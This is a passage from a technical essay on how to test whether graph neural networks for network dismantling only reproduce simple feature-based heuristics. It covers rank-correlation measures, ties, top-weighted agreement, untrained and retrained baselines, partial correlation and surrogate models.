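| Equal weights, standardised | A, C, B, D, F, E | A, C, B, D, F, E |
| Averaged ranks | A, C, B, F, D, E | A and C tied, B, D and F tied, E |
| Degree × (1 − clustering/2) | A, C, B, D, E, F | A, C, B, D, E, F |

Only the first component changes drastically when A's clustering changes. The other rules that use clustering have its direction built in, so a change in the correlation between the features cannot reverse it. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries and found a similar pattern. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences arose mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles and for methods that take their weights from the data. E has an unbalanced profile,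 with few links and the highest clustering, and it ties with C for moving the furthest.

Any test should include sorting by each feature separately. This requires no choices about weights or scaling, and it shows whether a model mostly follows a single feature. If a model's ranking correlates at 0.76 with the component and at 0.80 with degree, it is better to describe the ranking by degree, which is simpler. But sorting by single features cannot detect a model that combines them, and some features leave many nodes tied. On a sparse random network with k-core numbers from 0 to 3, sorting by k-core number divides 1,000 nodes into only four groups.

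**Equal weights.** Standardising the features, giving each the right sign for the task and adding them up is a sensible choice when the signs are clear but the relative importance is not. The OECD handbook reports that most composite indicators use equal weights. The drawback is that two features that measure the same thing count it twice. A high correlation doesn't prove that two features do this. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share with a website correlate at 0.88 but may still describe different aspects of technology adoption. It is similarly unclear whether degree and k-core number measure the same thing, since a node needs at least three links to have a k-core number of 3 but can have many links and a k-core number of 1.

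One way to combine the features is to rank the nodes by each feature and average the ranks. This suits networks with large hubs, because a hub with 10,000 links is only one place ahead of the next node. *Creating a Spatial Vulnerability Index for Environmental Health* (2024) describes a similar method that adds each region's percentiles with equal weights, and warns that weights from a principal component can produce a less valuable index.

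Averaging ranks discards the distances between nodes. Removing the lowest-ranked item can also reverse the order of the others, as the OECD handbook shows with seven indicators ranking four countries. A country gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. The totals are 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. If d is removed and the rest are scored again, c gets 8, b gets 7 and a gets 6. In a network, leaving out minor nodes, such as those with a single link, could likewise rearrange the nodes at the top.

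**An expert formula** encodes what people know about how the features affect the task. One example is degree × (1 − clustering/2). It includes an interaction between degree and clustering, which a weighted sum of the two can't represent. An expert formula can also stop a high value on one feature from making up for a low value on another. For example, da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare a country that scores 0.5 on two indicators with one that scores 1 and 0. An average treats them as equal, while a geometric mean gives the second country 0. But a geometric mean would work badly with clustering as a feature, because nearly every node in a sparse network would score 0.

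Experts disagree, and their choices can affect a ranking as much as the statistician's. In the handbook's technology index, switching from equal weights to weights based on experts' comparisons of pairs of indicators moves South Korea from fifth to second and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh, but Finland stays first under all five weighting methods. The handbook also cautions that expert weights may reflect local conditions and may not transfer, which is a concern when the same formula is used for both road and social networks.

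**Non-negative components** are a compromise that maximises the variance while forbidding negative weights. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026) builds its index both this way and with an ordinary first component. The constraint makes sense if every feature is first oriented so that higher values should mean a higher rank. For dismantling, that would mean replacing clustering with 1 minus clustering. Without that step, the constraint would have the same effect as omitting the centring, and clustering could never lower a node's score.

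A good basic set of rules for testing a model consists of the standardised first component, each feature alone, and equal weights with fixed directions. The set should also include an expert formula if a credible one exists, and averaged ranks if the features are very skewed. These rules should be settled before anyone looks at the model's ranking. Choosing the one that agrees best with the model afterwards is a mild form of fitting the weights to the model, which is a different test and needs different safeguards.

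### What to report with the ranking

A correlation with "the first principal component" is hard to interpret without the component's weights and its share of the variance. The weights show whether the heuristic ranking combines the features. A reader who saw weights of 1 and 0.04 for the component computed from the six nodes' raw values would know that the test compares the model with degree.

The share of variance shows how well one component can stand in for all the features. It should be compared with its minimum, which is 1/p for p standardised features. The 57% for the six nodes is close to the minimum of 50%, while the 67% on the eight-node network is well above its minimum of 25%. For the handbook's technology index, the share is 41.9%, against a minimum of 12.5%. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off for deciding how many components to keep.

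A high share of the variance can mislead if the features have not been scaled. Centring the six nodes' features without scaling them gives a first component with 98.6% of the variance, but only because the numbers in the degree column are larger. That component gives clustering almost no weight.

Weights can also understate a feature's influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and measured how much of each index's variation was associated with each variable. The results hardly ever matched the stated weights, because the variables were correlated and had unequal variances. The same problem occurs in the eight-node network, where the published procedure gives clustering a weight of only 0.16, but clustering correlates with the resulting scores at 0.86, mainly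 because it is correlated with the k-core number. Readers who saw only the weights might conclude that clustering had little to do with the heuristic ranking, and listing each feature's correlation with the scores next to its weight prevents that mistake.

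## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once the heuristic ranking is fixed, the next step is to measure how closely the model's ranking follows it. Tian and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation between removal sequences. The result depends on how the calculation handles ties, how much the bottom of the list counts, and whether both rankings describe the same network, so two careful analysts could report quite different levels of agreement for the same model.

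### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the items' positions in the two rankings. For N items without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), the formula used earlier, where d is the difference between an item's two positions.

Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs,

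τ = (P − Q) / (N(N − 1)/2).

The six nodes from the previous section, ranked by degree, are A, B, C, D, E, F. Suppose a model ranks them D, A, B, C, E, F. Node D moves up three places, and A, B and C each move down one, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. The three pairs that match D with A, B and C are discordant and the other 12 are concordant, so τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60.

Suppose a second model ranks the nodes B, A, D, C, F, E. Three pairs are again discordant, and τ is still 0.60. But every node has moved only one place, so Σd² is 6 and ρ rises to 0.83. Spearman's coefficient is more sensitive than Kendall's to a few long moves because it squares the differences in rank.

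Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret than Spearman's, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is 80% when τ is 0.60. Kendall's coefficient is also usually smaller. If GDM's scores and the heuristic scores followed a joint normal distribution, GDM's Spearman coefficient of 0.762 would correspond to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.57. Verbal labels for one coefficient therefore don't apply to the other. *M-Centrality* (2023), which proposes a way to find key nodes, calls a Kendall coefficient between 0.5 and 0.7 "moderate" and one between 0.7 and 0.9 "high". Applied to GDM's Spearman coefficient, those labels would rate the correlation "high", even though the corresponding Kendall coefficient would be "moderate".

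### Ties

*Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (2026) points out that ties are common in measures of node importance. In a random network with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, like the one in Tian and colleagues' test, about 14% of node pairs have the same degree, and far more have the same k-core number.

A removal sequence doesn't show these ties, because the software has to remove one of the tied nodes first. In the eight-node network, A, B and C have the same degree, and so do E, F and G. Spearman's correlation between degree and the model order D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H can range from 0.52 to 0.86, depending only on how the software orders the tied nodes.

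The tie-corrected Spearman coefficient gives each tied item the average of its group's positions. A, B and C occupy positions 2, 3 and 4, so each gets 3, and E, F and G each get 6. The Pearson correlation between these averaged positions and the model's positions is 0.73. The shortcut formula with Σd² is not exact when there are ties.

The usual correction for Kendall's coefficient is called τ_b. Dachille, Mallman-Trenn and colleagues (2026), in *BRAVA-GNN*, use it to evaluate a graph neural network that ranks nodes by how many shortest paths run through them. They chose it because nodes at the edge of a network, or in symmetric positions, often have identical scores. The formula is

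τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and U the number tied only in the second. Degree ties 6 of the 28 pairs in the eight-node network. The model agrees with degree on 19 of the other 22 and reverses three, by putting F ahead of A, B and C. That gives 16/√(22 × 28), or 0.64.

Neither corrected coefficient can reach 1 when only one of the rankings has ties. A model that ranked nodes of different degree in degree order, and also separated the nodes tied on degree, would score 0.95 on Spearman's coefficient and 0.89 on τ_b. Such a model would never contradict the degree ranking, but it must be using some information that degree lacks. It is therefore useful to report how many pairs the heuristic leaves tied, and what share of the remaining pairs the model orders the same way as the heuristic (here 19 of 22, or 86%).

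Tie-breaking can also create agreement. If both rankings leave the same nodes tied and the software sorts the ties by node number, those nodes will appear in the same order in both sequences only because of their numbering. Node numbers may also be related to degree. In a Barabási–Albert network, nodes join one at a time and the early ones tend to collect the most links, so sorting by number is partly sorting by degree.

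Correlating scores instead of removal sequences is the best way to avoid these problems. GDM's removal sequence can also differ from its score order because Grassia and colleagues remove a node only if it still belongs to the largest connected component. Under that rule, sorting the eight nodes by degree would remove D and then E, because A, B and C are no longer in the largest component once D is gone.

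### Agreement at the top of the list

If the items ranked 1 to 50 in a list of 1,000 swap places with those ranked 51 to 100, a hundred items move 50 places each, so Σd² is 250,000. Spearman's coefficient between the old and new rankings is 0.9985 and Kendall's is 0.990, yet the two top-50 lists have no item in common. If the items were people, a health official with 50 vaccines would give them to an entirely different group under each ranking.

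A similar problem could hide what a dismantling model has learned. Suppose a model follows the heuristic ranking except that it moves ten nodes from the bottom to the top because they are bridges with few links. Those ten nodes might account for all of the model's advantage, but Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.94 and Kendall's 0.96.

Two rankings can have a high Kendall coefficient even when one of them has serious errors. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) compares several measures of importance on the links between Wikipedia pages. Two of them, closeness and harmonic centrality, are based on a page's distances from other pages. They agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages, so their Kendall coefficient is very high, but closeness misplaces the other 11% so badly that its ranking is useless. The bottom of a list can also make agreement look too low. All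 the correlations are considerably lower for pages with only one or two incoming links, because the order of those pages is mostly noise.

Three kinds of measure give more weight to the top.

Overlap at k is the number of items that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. For two unrelated rankings it averages k/N, which is 5% for the top 50 of 1,000. It ignores the order within the top k, which is appropriate if someone will treat or remove all k items at once. The overlap can change quickly with k. For the swapped blocks it is 0 at k = 50, 0.67 at k = 75 and 1 at k = 100, so it is best to plot it over a range of k.

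When nodes tie at the cut-off, the measured overlap can depend on how the ties are broken. A random network with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 4 has about 51 nodes with eight or more links, and another 60 or so with exactly seven. A top 75 by degree would include about 24 of those 60, chosen arbitrarily. The analyst can move the cut-off to a point where the scores differ, or average the overlap over many random tie-breaks.

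Weighted Kendall correlation gives each pair of items a weight. It equals the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. A common weight for the items in positions r and s is 1/r + 1/s. With this weight, the coefficient for the swapped blocks is still 0.93, because each top item forms a heavily weighted, concordant pair with each of the 900 items below the blocks. A weight of 1/(r × s) puts more of the total on pairs in which both items rank high, and lowers the coefficient to 0.77.

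Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap at every depth, with weights that shrink as the depth grows:

RBO = (1 − p) × [overlap at 1 + p × (overlap at 2) + p² × (overlap at 3) + …].

The parameter p, which is between 0 and 1, can be thought of as the probability that someone reading down the list continues to the next item, so a reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average. With p = 0.98, an average of 50 items, the swapped blocks have an RBO of 0.26.

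| Measure | Swapped blocks | Average for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.9985 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.990 | 0 |
| Weighted Kendall, weight 1/r + 1/s | 0.93 | 0 |
| Weighted Kendall, weight 1/(r × s) | 0.77 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| RBO, p = 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Overlap at 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Overlap at 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

The measures in the table give values from 0 to 1 for the same two rankings, so an analyst who picks the measure after seeing the values can support almost any conclusion.

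### Choosing the cut-off

The task usually determines k, the number of top-ranked items to compare. With 50 vaccines, k is 50. If the aim is to shrink the largest component to a given size, a sensible k is the number of removals needed to reach that size using the better of the two rankings.

That is often a small part of the network. In a social network of 610 people shown by Tian and colleagues, MIND shrinks the largest component to 10% by removing 7% of the nodes, or about 43 people. Around 86% of all pairs in that network include none of the 43, so a Kendall coefficient for the whole list would mostly measure the order of people who don't need to be removed. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the median share of nodes removed to reach the same 10% target was 14.7% for MIND, 16.1% for both GDM and adaptive degree, and 20.0% for static degree. For this target, a cut-off between 15% and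 20% of the nodes is a reasonable default.

The 10% target also affects MIND's training. Tian and colleagues ended each run once the largest component fell below 10% of the original network, so MIND was never trained to order the removals after that point. If the correlation of 0.349 covers all 1,000 nodes, much of it reflects an order that MIND never learned. This could make MIND look more independent of the features than its trained choices are.

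### Static and adaptive sequences

GDM's ranking and the heuristic ranking are both static, while Yang and colleagues classify MIND as adaptive. Each removal changes the features of the remaining nodes, so a static heuristic will tend to agree less with an adaptive sequence, whatever the model has learned.

A model's rank correlation with static degree can wrongly suggest that the model has learned something beyond degree. The order D, F, A, B, G, C, E, H, which has the lowest possible AUC on the eight-node network, has a tie-corrected Spearman correlation of 0.65 with static degree. But adaptive degree, which recounts the links after each removal, could produce the same order with the right tie-breaks, because each node has the most remaining links, or ties for the most, when it is removed.

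One remedy is to compare first-step scores. MIND gives every node a probability of being removed first, so the analyst can rank the nodes of the intact network by this probability and correlate that ranking with the static heuristic's. Adaptive degree would then agree perfectly with static degree, because the two rules are identical before the first removal. However, MIND's policy learns to pick the next node, so the order of nodes with very low probabilities may mean little. A top-weighted measure therefore suits these scores better than a whole-list correlation.

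Another remedy is to recompute the heuristic after each removal. If the heuristic generates its own adaptive sequence, which is then correlated with the model's, small early differences can make the two sequences diverge. On the eight-node network, adaptive degree gives D, A, F, B, G, C, E, H with alphabetical tie-breaks and D, G, C, F, B, H, E, A with reverse alphabetical tie-breaks. The correlation between these two sequences is only 0.29, even though both use the same degree rule.

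A better method is to follow the model's own removals. Before each removal, the analyst calculates the heuristic on the remaining network and records the rank of the node the model removes next. One way to summarise the results is the share of steps on which the model removes the heuristic's top node, or one tied for top. By this measure, both versions of adaptive degree agree with the rule at every step. If the heuristic is a principal component, its weights and the feature scaling should stay fixed at their values for the intact network. Otherwise the component could change direction partway through, as it did when one clustering value changed in the six-node example.

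All this assumes that MIND rescored the network after every removal in the test, which Tian and colleagues do not state. They trained it that way, but their reported running times raise some doubt about the largest networks. Their poster lists about 0.25 seconds for one scoring pass over a network of 1.5 million nodes, so removing a tenth of those nodes with a new pass each time would take about ten hours. They also state that MIND's computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges, which fits a single pass but not one pass per removal. They may have removed nodes in batches on large networks.

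Repeatedly scoring a 1,000-node network takes little compute, so MIND's sequence in the test was probably adaptive. If MIND scored the network only once, the mismatch between static and adaptive rankings could not explain the low correlation of 0.349, which would then be better evidence that MIND departs from the features. A repeat of the test would be easier to interpret if it reported how often the model rescored the network.

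### Significance and repetition

For two unrelated rankings of 1,000 independent items, Spearman's coefficient has a standard error of 1/√999, or about 0.03. A correlation of about 0.06 is therefore significant at the 5% level. For Kendall's coefficient, the threshold is about 0.04. With a million items, a Spearman coefficient of 0.002 would be significant.

A correlation of 0.06 is still tiny. At that level, an item's two positions typically differ by 396 places, compared with 408 for unrelated rankings. Statistical significance also doesn't distinguish GDM from MIND, because even MIND's 0.349 is 11 standard errors from zero. The size of the coefficient is what matters, and it is preferably reported with a confidence interval. If the nodes were independent, the 95% interval around GDM's 0.762 would run from about 0.73 to 0.79.

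The nodes of a network are not independent, because linked nodes tend to have related features and scores. A thousand nodes therefore hold less information than a thousand independent observations, and an interval that assumes independence is probably too narrow.

The solution is to repeat the test on many networks and treat each network as one observation. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2025) calculates Kendall's coefficient for each pair of 16 measures of node importance on each of 80 real networks, then averages over the networks. The spread should be reported as well as the average. Dachille and colleagues found that agreement between their model's ranking and the true one ranged from 0.60 on a patent citation network to 0.99 on a network of Wikipedia editors' messages.

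They also trained their model five times with different random seeds. On most networks the results barely changed, but on one social network the coefficient averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Someone who tested only one trained model could easily mistake variation between seeds for a property of the method.

The coefficients should be calculated within each network before averaging. Suppose two networks have 500 nodes each, and the model's scores are unrelated to the heuristic scores within either network. If one network is denser, and all its nodes therefore have higher values on both scores than any node in the other, ranking all 1,000 nodes together gives a Spearman coefficient of about 0.75. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, found a similar effect when they used properties of whole networks to predict how hard they are to dismantle.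 Degree inequality explained 95% of the variance in difficulty across networks from three different random generators, but only 25% among networks from the same generator.

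## Deciding how much agreement to expect

A Spearman correlation of 0.7 between a model's ranking and the heuristic ranking could mean that the model barely goes beyond its features, or that it learned the task well from features that were already good. To tell which, an analyst needs to know the same correlation for a retrained copy of the model, an untrained one, and a perfect one. Tian and colleagues compared GDM's 0.762 only with MIND's 0.349, and MIND differs from GDM in too many ways to serve as any of these three comparisons.

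### Retraining the same model

Training involves chance. A number called the seed determines the network's initial weights and often the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds can produce different rankings, and when they do, no heuristic can match both perfectly.

Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 copies of each of two popular graph neural networks to sort nodes into classes, changing only the initial weights (*On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*). On a network of computer products, one type averaged 81% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Yet two copies of it gave different answers for 10.5% of the nodes on average, and for a third of the nodes that one of them got wrong.

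Removal orders can vary in the same way. On the eight-node network, the orders D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H and D, G, A, B, C, F, E, H both have an AUC of 0.234, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.62. Degree has a tie-corrected correlation of 0.73 with each. A heuristic can therefore agree with a run better than a second run does, because the second run, unlike the heuristic, adds its own random variation.

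The highest average correlation a heuristic can have with the runs is the square root of the average correlation between runs. A node's rank in one run is its average rank over all possible runs plus a random deviation. If the average ranks account for a share s of the variance, two runs correlate at s on average. The average ranks correlate with a single run at √s, and no fixed ranking can do better on average. A seed-to-seed correlation of 0.62 therefore gives a limit of 0.79.

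*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate the seed-to-seed figure, which is to train ten versions and average the correlations of all 45 pairs. The claim being tested determines what should vary between versions. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend averaging over anything that the reported result does not name. For a claim about GDM in general, each version should therefore have a new set of random training networks as well as new initial weights. For a claim about a three-layer GDM, every version should have three layers.

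Dividing the observed correlation by the limit shows how closely the heuristic matches the part of the ranking that stays consistent across retraining. If GDM's seed-to-seed correlation were 0.90, the limit would be 0.95 and GDM's observed correlation of 0.762 would become 0.80. If the seed-to-seed correlation were 0.60, the limit would be 0.77 and the result would be 0.98, so the heuristic would reproduce almost everything that GDM ranks consistently.

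This is Spearman's correction for noise, and it is unreliable when runs agree poorly. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to learn, within each of 100 classes. In 70 of them, it produced correlations above 1 in magnitude, which are impossible. They suggest correcting only when the agreement between runs is clearly above zero, and then dividing by a cautious upper estimate of that agreement. The uncorrected figure should always appear alongside the corrected one.

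### Leaving the model untrained

Using an untrained network as a control comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter to an image classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced classifiers' trained weights with random ones and made the maps again. With one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, the maps hardly changed, so they could not show what the classifier had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

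The same check works for rankings. If an untrained copy of a model already correlates with the heuristic at 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 after training is no evidence that the model learned to follow the features.

An untrained copy of GDM could easily score that high, because its inputs are the features. Suppose degree is the only input and one round of message passing averages it over each node and its neighbours with equal weights. On the eight-node network, this gives scores of 3.25 for A, B and C, 3 for D, 2.67 for E, 2 for F, 1.67 for G and 1.5 for H. This ranking has a correlation of 0.82 with degree, compared with 0.73 for the better order D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H. A model that learned the better order would have become less correlated with degree during training, even though 0.73 looks like heavy reliance on it.

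Message passing can also produce a node's degree from inputs that don't contain it. In MIND, all nodes start with identical vectors, so in the first round every neighbour sends the same message, whatever the weights. Each node's new vector is then one fixed vector plus its degree times another fixed vector. Tian and colleagues also prove that, for one common way of normalising the messages, repeated rounds without non-linear steps converge on the square root of degree, which ranks nodes in the same order as degree.

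In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings*, Wang, Kaddour and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence of this in graph neural networks whose nodes are the atoms of a molecule. They fitted linear models to predict an atom's degree from its vector. The mean squared error was 0.001 with an untrained network and between 0.009 and 0.199 with networks trained by nine methods. The untrained network's advantage disappeared when they randomly initialised its weights in other ways, so the control should use the same initialisation as the model under test.

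A graph network can help with a task even before it is trained. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) classified scientific papers in the Cora citation network. A linear classifier reached 60.2% accuracy using only the papers' words, 73.2% using the output of an untrained graph network, and 80.1% using that network's output after training without labels. On another citation network, CiteSeer, however, the untrained graph network did worse than the words alone (59.1% against 62.4%). The untrained baseline therefore has to be measured on the same data as the trained model.

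A fully untrained model has a random last layer, which can reverse its ranking. Its correlation with degree may be as likely to be −0.8 as 0.8, in which case the average over seeds would be a misleading zero. One solution is to use the absolute value of each correlation. Another is to keep the message-passing layers random and train only the last layer, much as Wang and colleagues and Copetti and colleagues did. That layer needs enough training. In one of Copetti and colleagues' experiments, which used a briefly trained classifier, training the network gave a gain of 9.6 points. Matching the sizes of the trained and untrained vectors reduced the gain to 1.2 points without changing any of the network's weights.

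One untrained copy is not enough, because the correlation varies between random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes calculating a p-value from many untrained copies. If 4 of 99 untrained copies match or exceed the trained model's correlation, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05.

Measuring how strongly untrained copies of GDM correlate with the heuristic would help to test Tian and colleagues' view that GDM's bias comes from where its nodes start in the vector space. A correlation of about 0.76 would fit their account. If it were only 0.2, training must have moved GDM towards the features, presumably because they helped it predict its training labels.

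### Comparing both rankings with the correct answer

A model can agree with a heuristic because both are right. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* reports a Kendall correlation of 0.886 between degree and exact betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run through a node, on random networks of 200 nodes. A perfect model of betweenness would therefore have the same correlation with degree on these networks without copying it.

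The trained network in that study had a Kendall correlation of 0.851 with exact betweenness. Ignoring ties, the network put 7.5% of node pairs in the wrong order, and degree put 5.7%. The network and degree can therefore disagree on at most the sum, 13.2% of pairs, so the Kendall correlation between them must be at least 0.74. Someone who saw only that correlation might conclude that the network was copying degree.

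For dismantling, the correct answer is harder to get. Brute force works on very small networks, and one way to turn its results into a ranking is to use the method that produced GDM's training labels. For larger networks, the best substitute is the removal order of a strong solver. Yang and colleagues found that, among non-learning methods, BPD, CoreHD and Min-Sum were best at shrinking the largest component to a target size, while Explosive Immunization ranked best on AUC. The solver should not depend too heavily on the features under test. CoreHD, for example, repeatedly removes the node with the most links in the network's 2-core, so it would tend to agree with any heuristic built from degree and k-core number.

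Partial rank correlation removes the agreement that comes from the correct answer. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Rank the nodes by the model, by the heuristic and by the correct answer.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the model's ranks from the correct ranks, and another that predicts the heuristic's ranks from them. Keep the prediction errors.
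3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of errors.

With a single correct ranking, this is the same as

(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)),

where a is the correlation between model and heuristic, b between model and truth, and c between heuristic and truth.

Suppose a is 0.7 and both b and c are 0.8. If the model's errors were unrelated to the heuristic's, the expected correlation between the two rankings would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The observed 0.7 is only 0.06 higher, and the partial correlation is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. Most of the agreement therefore arises because both rankings are fairly accurate.

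If the model were just a noisy copy of the heuristic, its correlation with the truth would instead be about 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the partial correlation between model and heuristic would rise to 0.51.

The same formula can measure the model's agreement with the truth after removing the heuristic's contribution. This partial correlation is 0.56 in the original example and zero for the noisy copy. A positive value is the more direct sign that a model captures information the heuristic misses, although the model could still just be weighting the same features better.

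### When partial correlation misleads

**A noisy correct answer** makes the formula remove too little of the shared accuracy. A solver's ranking contains errors and may differ between runs, and this noise lowers both b and c. In the example, suppose the solver's ranking has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of its variance reflects the correct ranking. Spearman's correction raises b and c from 0.80 to 0.84, and the partial correlation falls from 0.17 to −0.04. A small amount of noise in the solver's ranking could therefore account for all the remaining agreement.

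**Non-linear relations** cause a similar error. Suppose the model and the heuristic both separate the more important half of the nodes from the less important half perfectly, but order the nodes within each half at random. The correlations between the model's ranking, the heuristic's ranking and the correct ranking are then all 0.75, and the partial correlation between the model and the heuristic, controlling for the correct ranking, is 0.43. The two rankings share only the correct division into halves. A straight line through the ranks cannot fully represent that division, so some of it remains in the prediction errors. Calculating the correlation separately among nodes with similar correct ranks would reveal the problem, because the correlation within each half would be about zero.

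Using ranks avoids some of these errors, but not all. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated one partial rank correlation with three different controls for the models' capability. The estimate was −0.077 with a linear control, −0.140 with a quadratic one and −0.148 with ranks. If the result changes this much with the form of the control, it is best to report all the estimates.

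### The same correlation with opposite verdicts

The table shows two invented models that both have a correlation of 0.70 with their heuristic.

| Spearman correlation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and heuristic | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two training runs | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Limit for any heuristic | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Untrained model and heuristic | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Model and truth | 0.40 | 0.80 |
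| Heuristic and truth | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Model and heuristic, controlling for truth | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| **Verdict** | **Mostly re-ranks its features** | **Little sign of copying** |

Model 1 agrees with the heuristic almost as closely as retraining allows. This agreement developed during training, and accuracy explains little of it. Model 2 could match the heuristic much more closely than it does, and its untrained version matched it slightly better. Most of Model 2's agreement disappears after controlling for the ground truth.

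A model could have both a high untrained level and a high partial correlation, for example if it started close to its features and training never corrected the features' errors. We would then conclude that the model mostly re-ranks its features, probably because of its architecture and inputs.

Tian and colleagues report none of these reference levels for GDM. They trained MIND five times in a separate experiment and reported how much its AUC varied, but not how well the removal orders agreed. The untrained level would be the easiest to add, since it only requires running GDM with random weights on the same 1,000-node network.

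## Finding the combination of features that best reproduces the model

A model's scores can be uncorrelated with the first principal component of its features even when the model only adds those features together. For example, a model could score each of the six nodes with invented degrees and clustering coefficients by adding its standardised degree to its standardised clustering. The scores would be 1.38 for B, 1.11 for E, 0.89 for A, −0.38 for D, −0.56 for C and −2.45 for F. The first principal component of the same two features ranks the nodes A, C, B, D, F, E. The squared differences in position sum to 34, so Spearman's correlation is 0.03, and the linear correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly zero.

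An analyst who saw those figures would probably conclude that the model went well beyond its features. The first principal component here is the difference between the two standardised features, which is always uncorrelated with their sum. The difference accounts for 57% of the variance and the sum for the other 43%, but the principal-component test uses only the difference. With more features, the test can mislead in more ways, because a model that follows any later component has no linear correlation with the first.

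The eight-node network gives a less extreme example. The formula "degree minus 1.5 times clustering" has a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the standardised first component of GDM's four features, lower than the 0.349 that Tian and colleagues found for MIND. A value like MIND's therefore does not rule out that a model computes a simple weighted sum of the same features. Because the component is itself a weighted sum of the four features, the 0.762 they found for GDM is a lower bound on the correlation between GDM's order and the best-matching weighted sum.

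### Fitting a surrogate

The remedy is to look for the best combination instead of fixing one in advance. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to another model's scores, not to the true answers. Building and testing one takes four steps:

1. Collect the features and the model's score for many items. If the model ends in a sigmoid, as GDM does, undo it by replacing each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)). This leaves the ranking unchanged and removes a curve that has nothing to do with how the model combines its features.
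2. Set some items aside. With network data it is safer to set aside whole networks, because linked nodes are not independent.
3. Fit the surrogate to the other items.
4. Predict the model's scores for the items set aside, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their mean).

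An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the scores exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for every item. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), which covers many kinds of surrogate, lists rank correlation as another way to measure the fit. Both are worth reporting, because a surrogate can rank the items correctly without matching their exact scores.

Step 2 matters because a flexible enough surrogate can fit any set of scores, even random ones. For example, a weighted sum of five features plus a constant can match any six scores perfectly. A surrogate with four weights has little capacity to memorise the scores of 1,000 nodes, but some of the surrogates below have thousands of adjustable values and could memorise the scores of a whole network.

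### A ladder of surrogates

The number from a single surrogate is hard to interpret alone. Fitting a series of surrogates, each able to represent something the previous one could not, shows what kind of combination the model uses.

The last column of the table comes from an invented model with the score

2x₁ − x₂ + x₁² + x₁x₂ + n₁ + n₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are a node's own standardised features, and n₁ and n₂ are the standardised averages of those features over its neighbours. If all four are independent and normally distributed, the six terms contribute 4, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 to the variance of the score, a total of 10. The R² values are the best that each surrogate could reach with unlimited data.

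| Surrogate | What it adds | Claim it bears on | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | A straight line in one feature | (a), if the fixed rule is to sort by that feature | 0.4 |
| Linear | A fitted weight for every feature | (a) | 0.5 |
| Additive with curves | A separate curve for each feature | (b), non-linearity | 0.7 |
| Boosted trees | Interactions between features | (b), interactions | 0.8 |
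| Boosted trees with neighbours' features | Information from outside the node's row | (c) | 1.0 |

Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In this example, each rise in R² equals the share of the score's variance that the new ingredient explains, so interactions explain 10% and the neighbours 20%. When features are correlated, the shares overlap and depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. Any gap should also recur across several networks.

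If the linear surrogate has an R² close to 1 on unseen networks, the model's ranking is a reweighting of its features, and only claim (a) can matter. For the two-feature model at the start of this section, the linear surrogate would have equal weights and an R² of 1.

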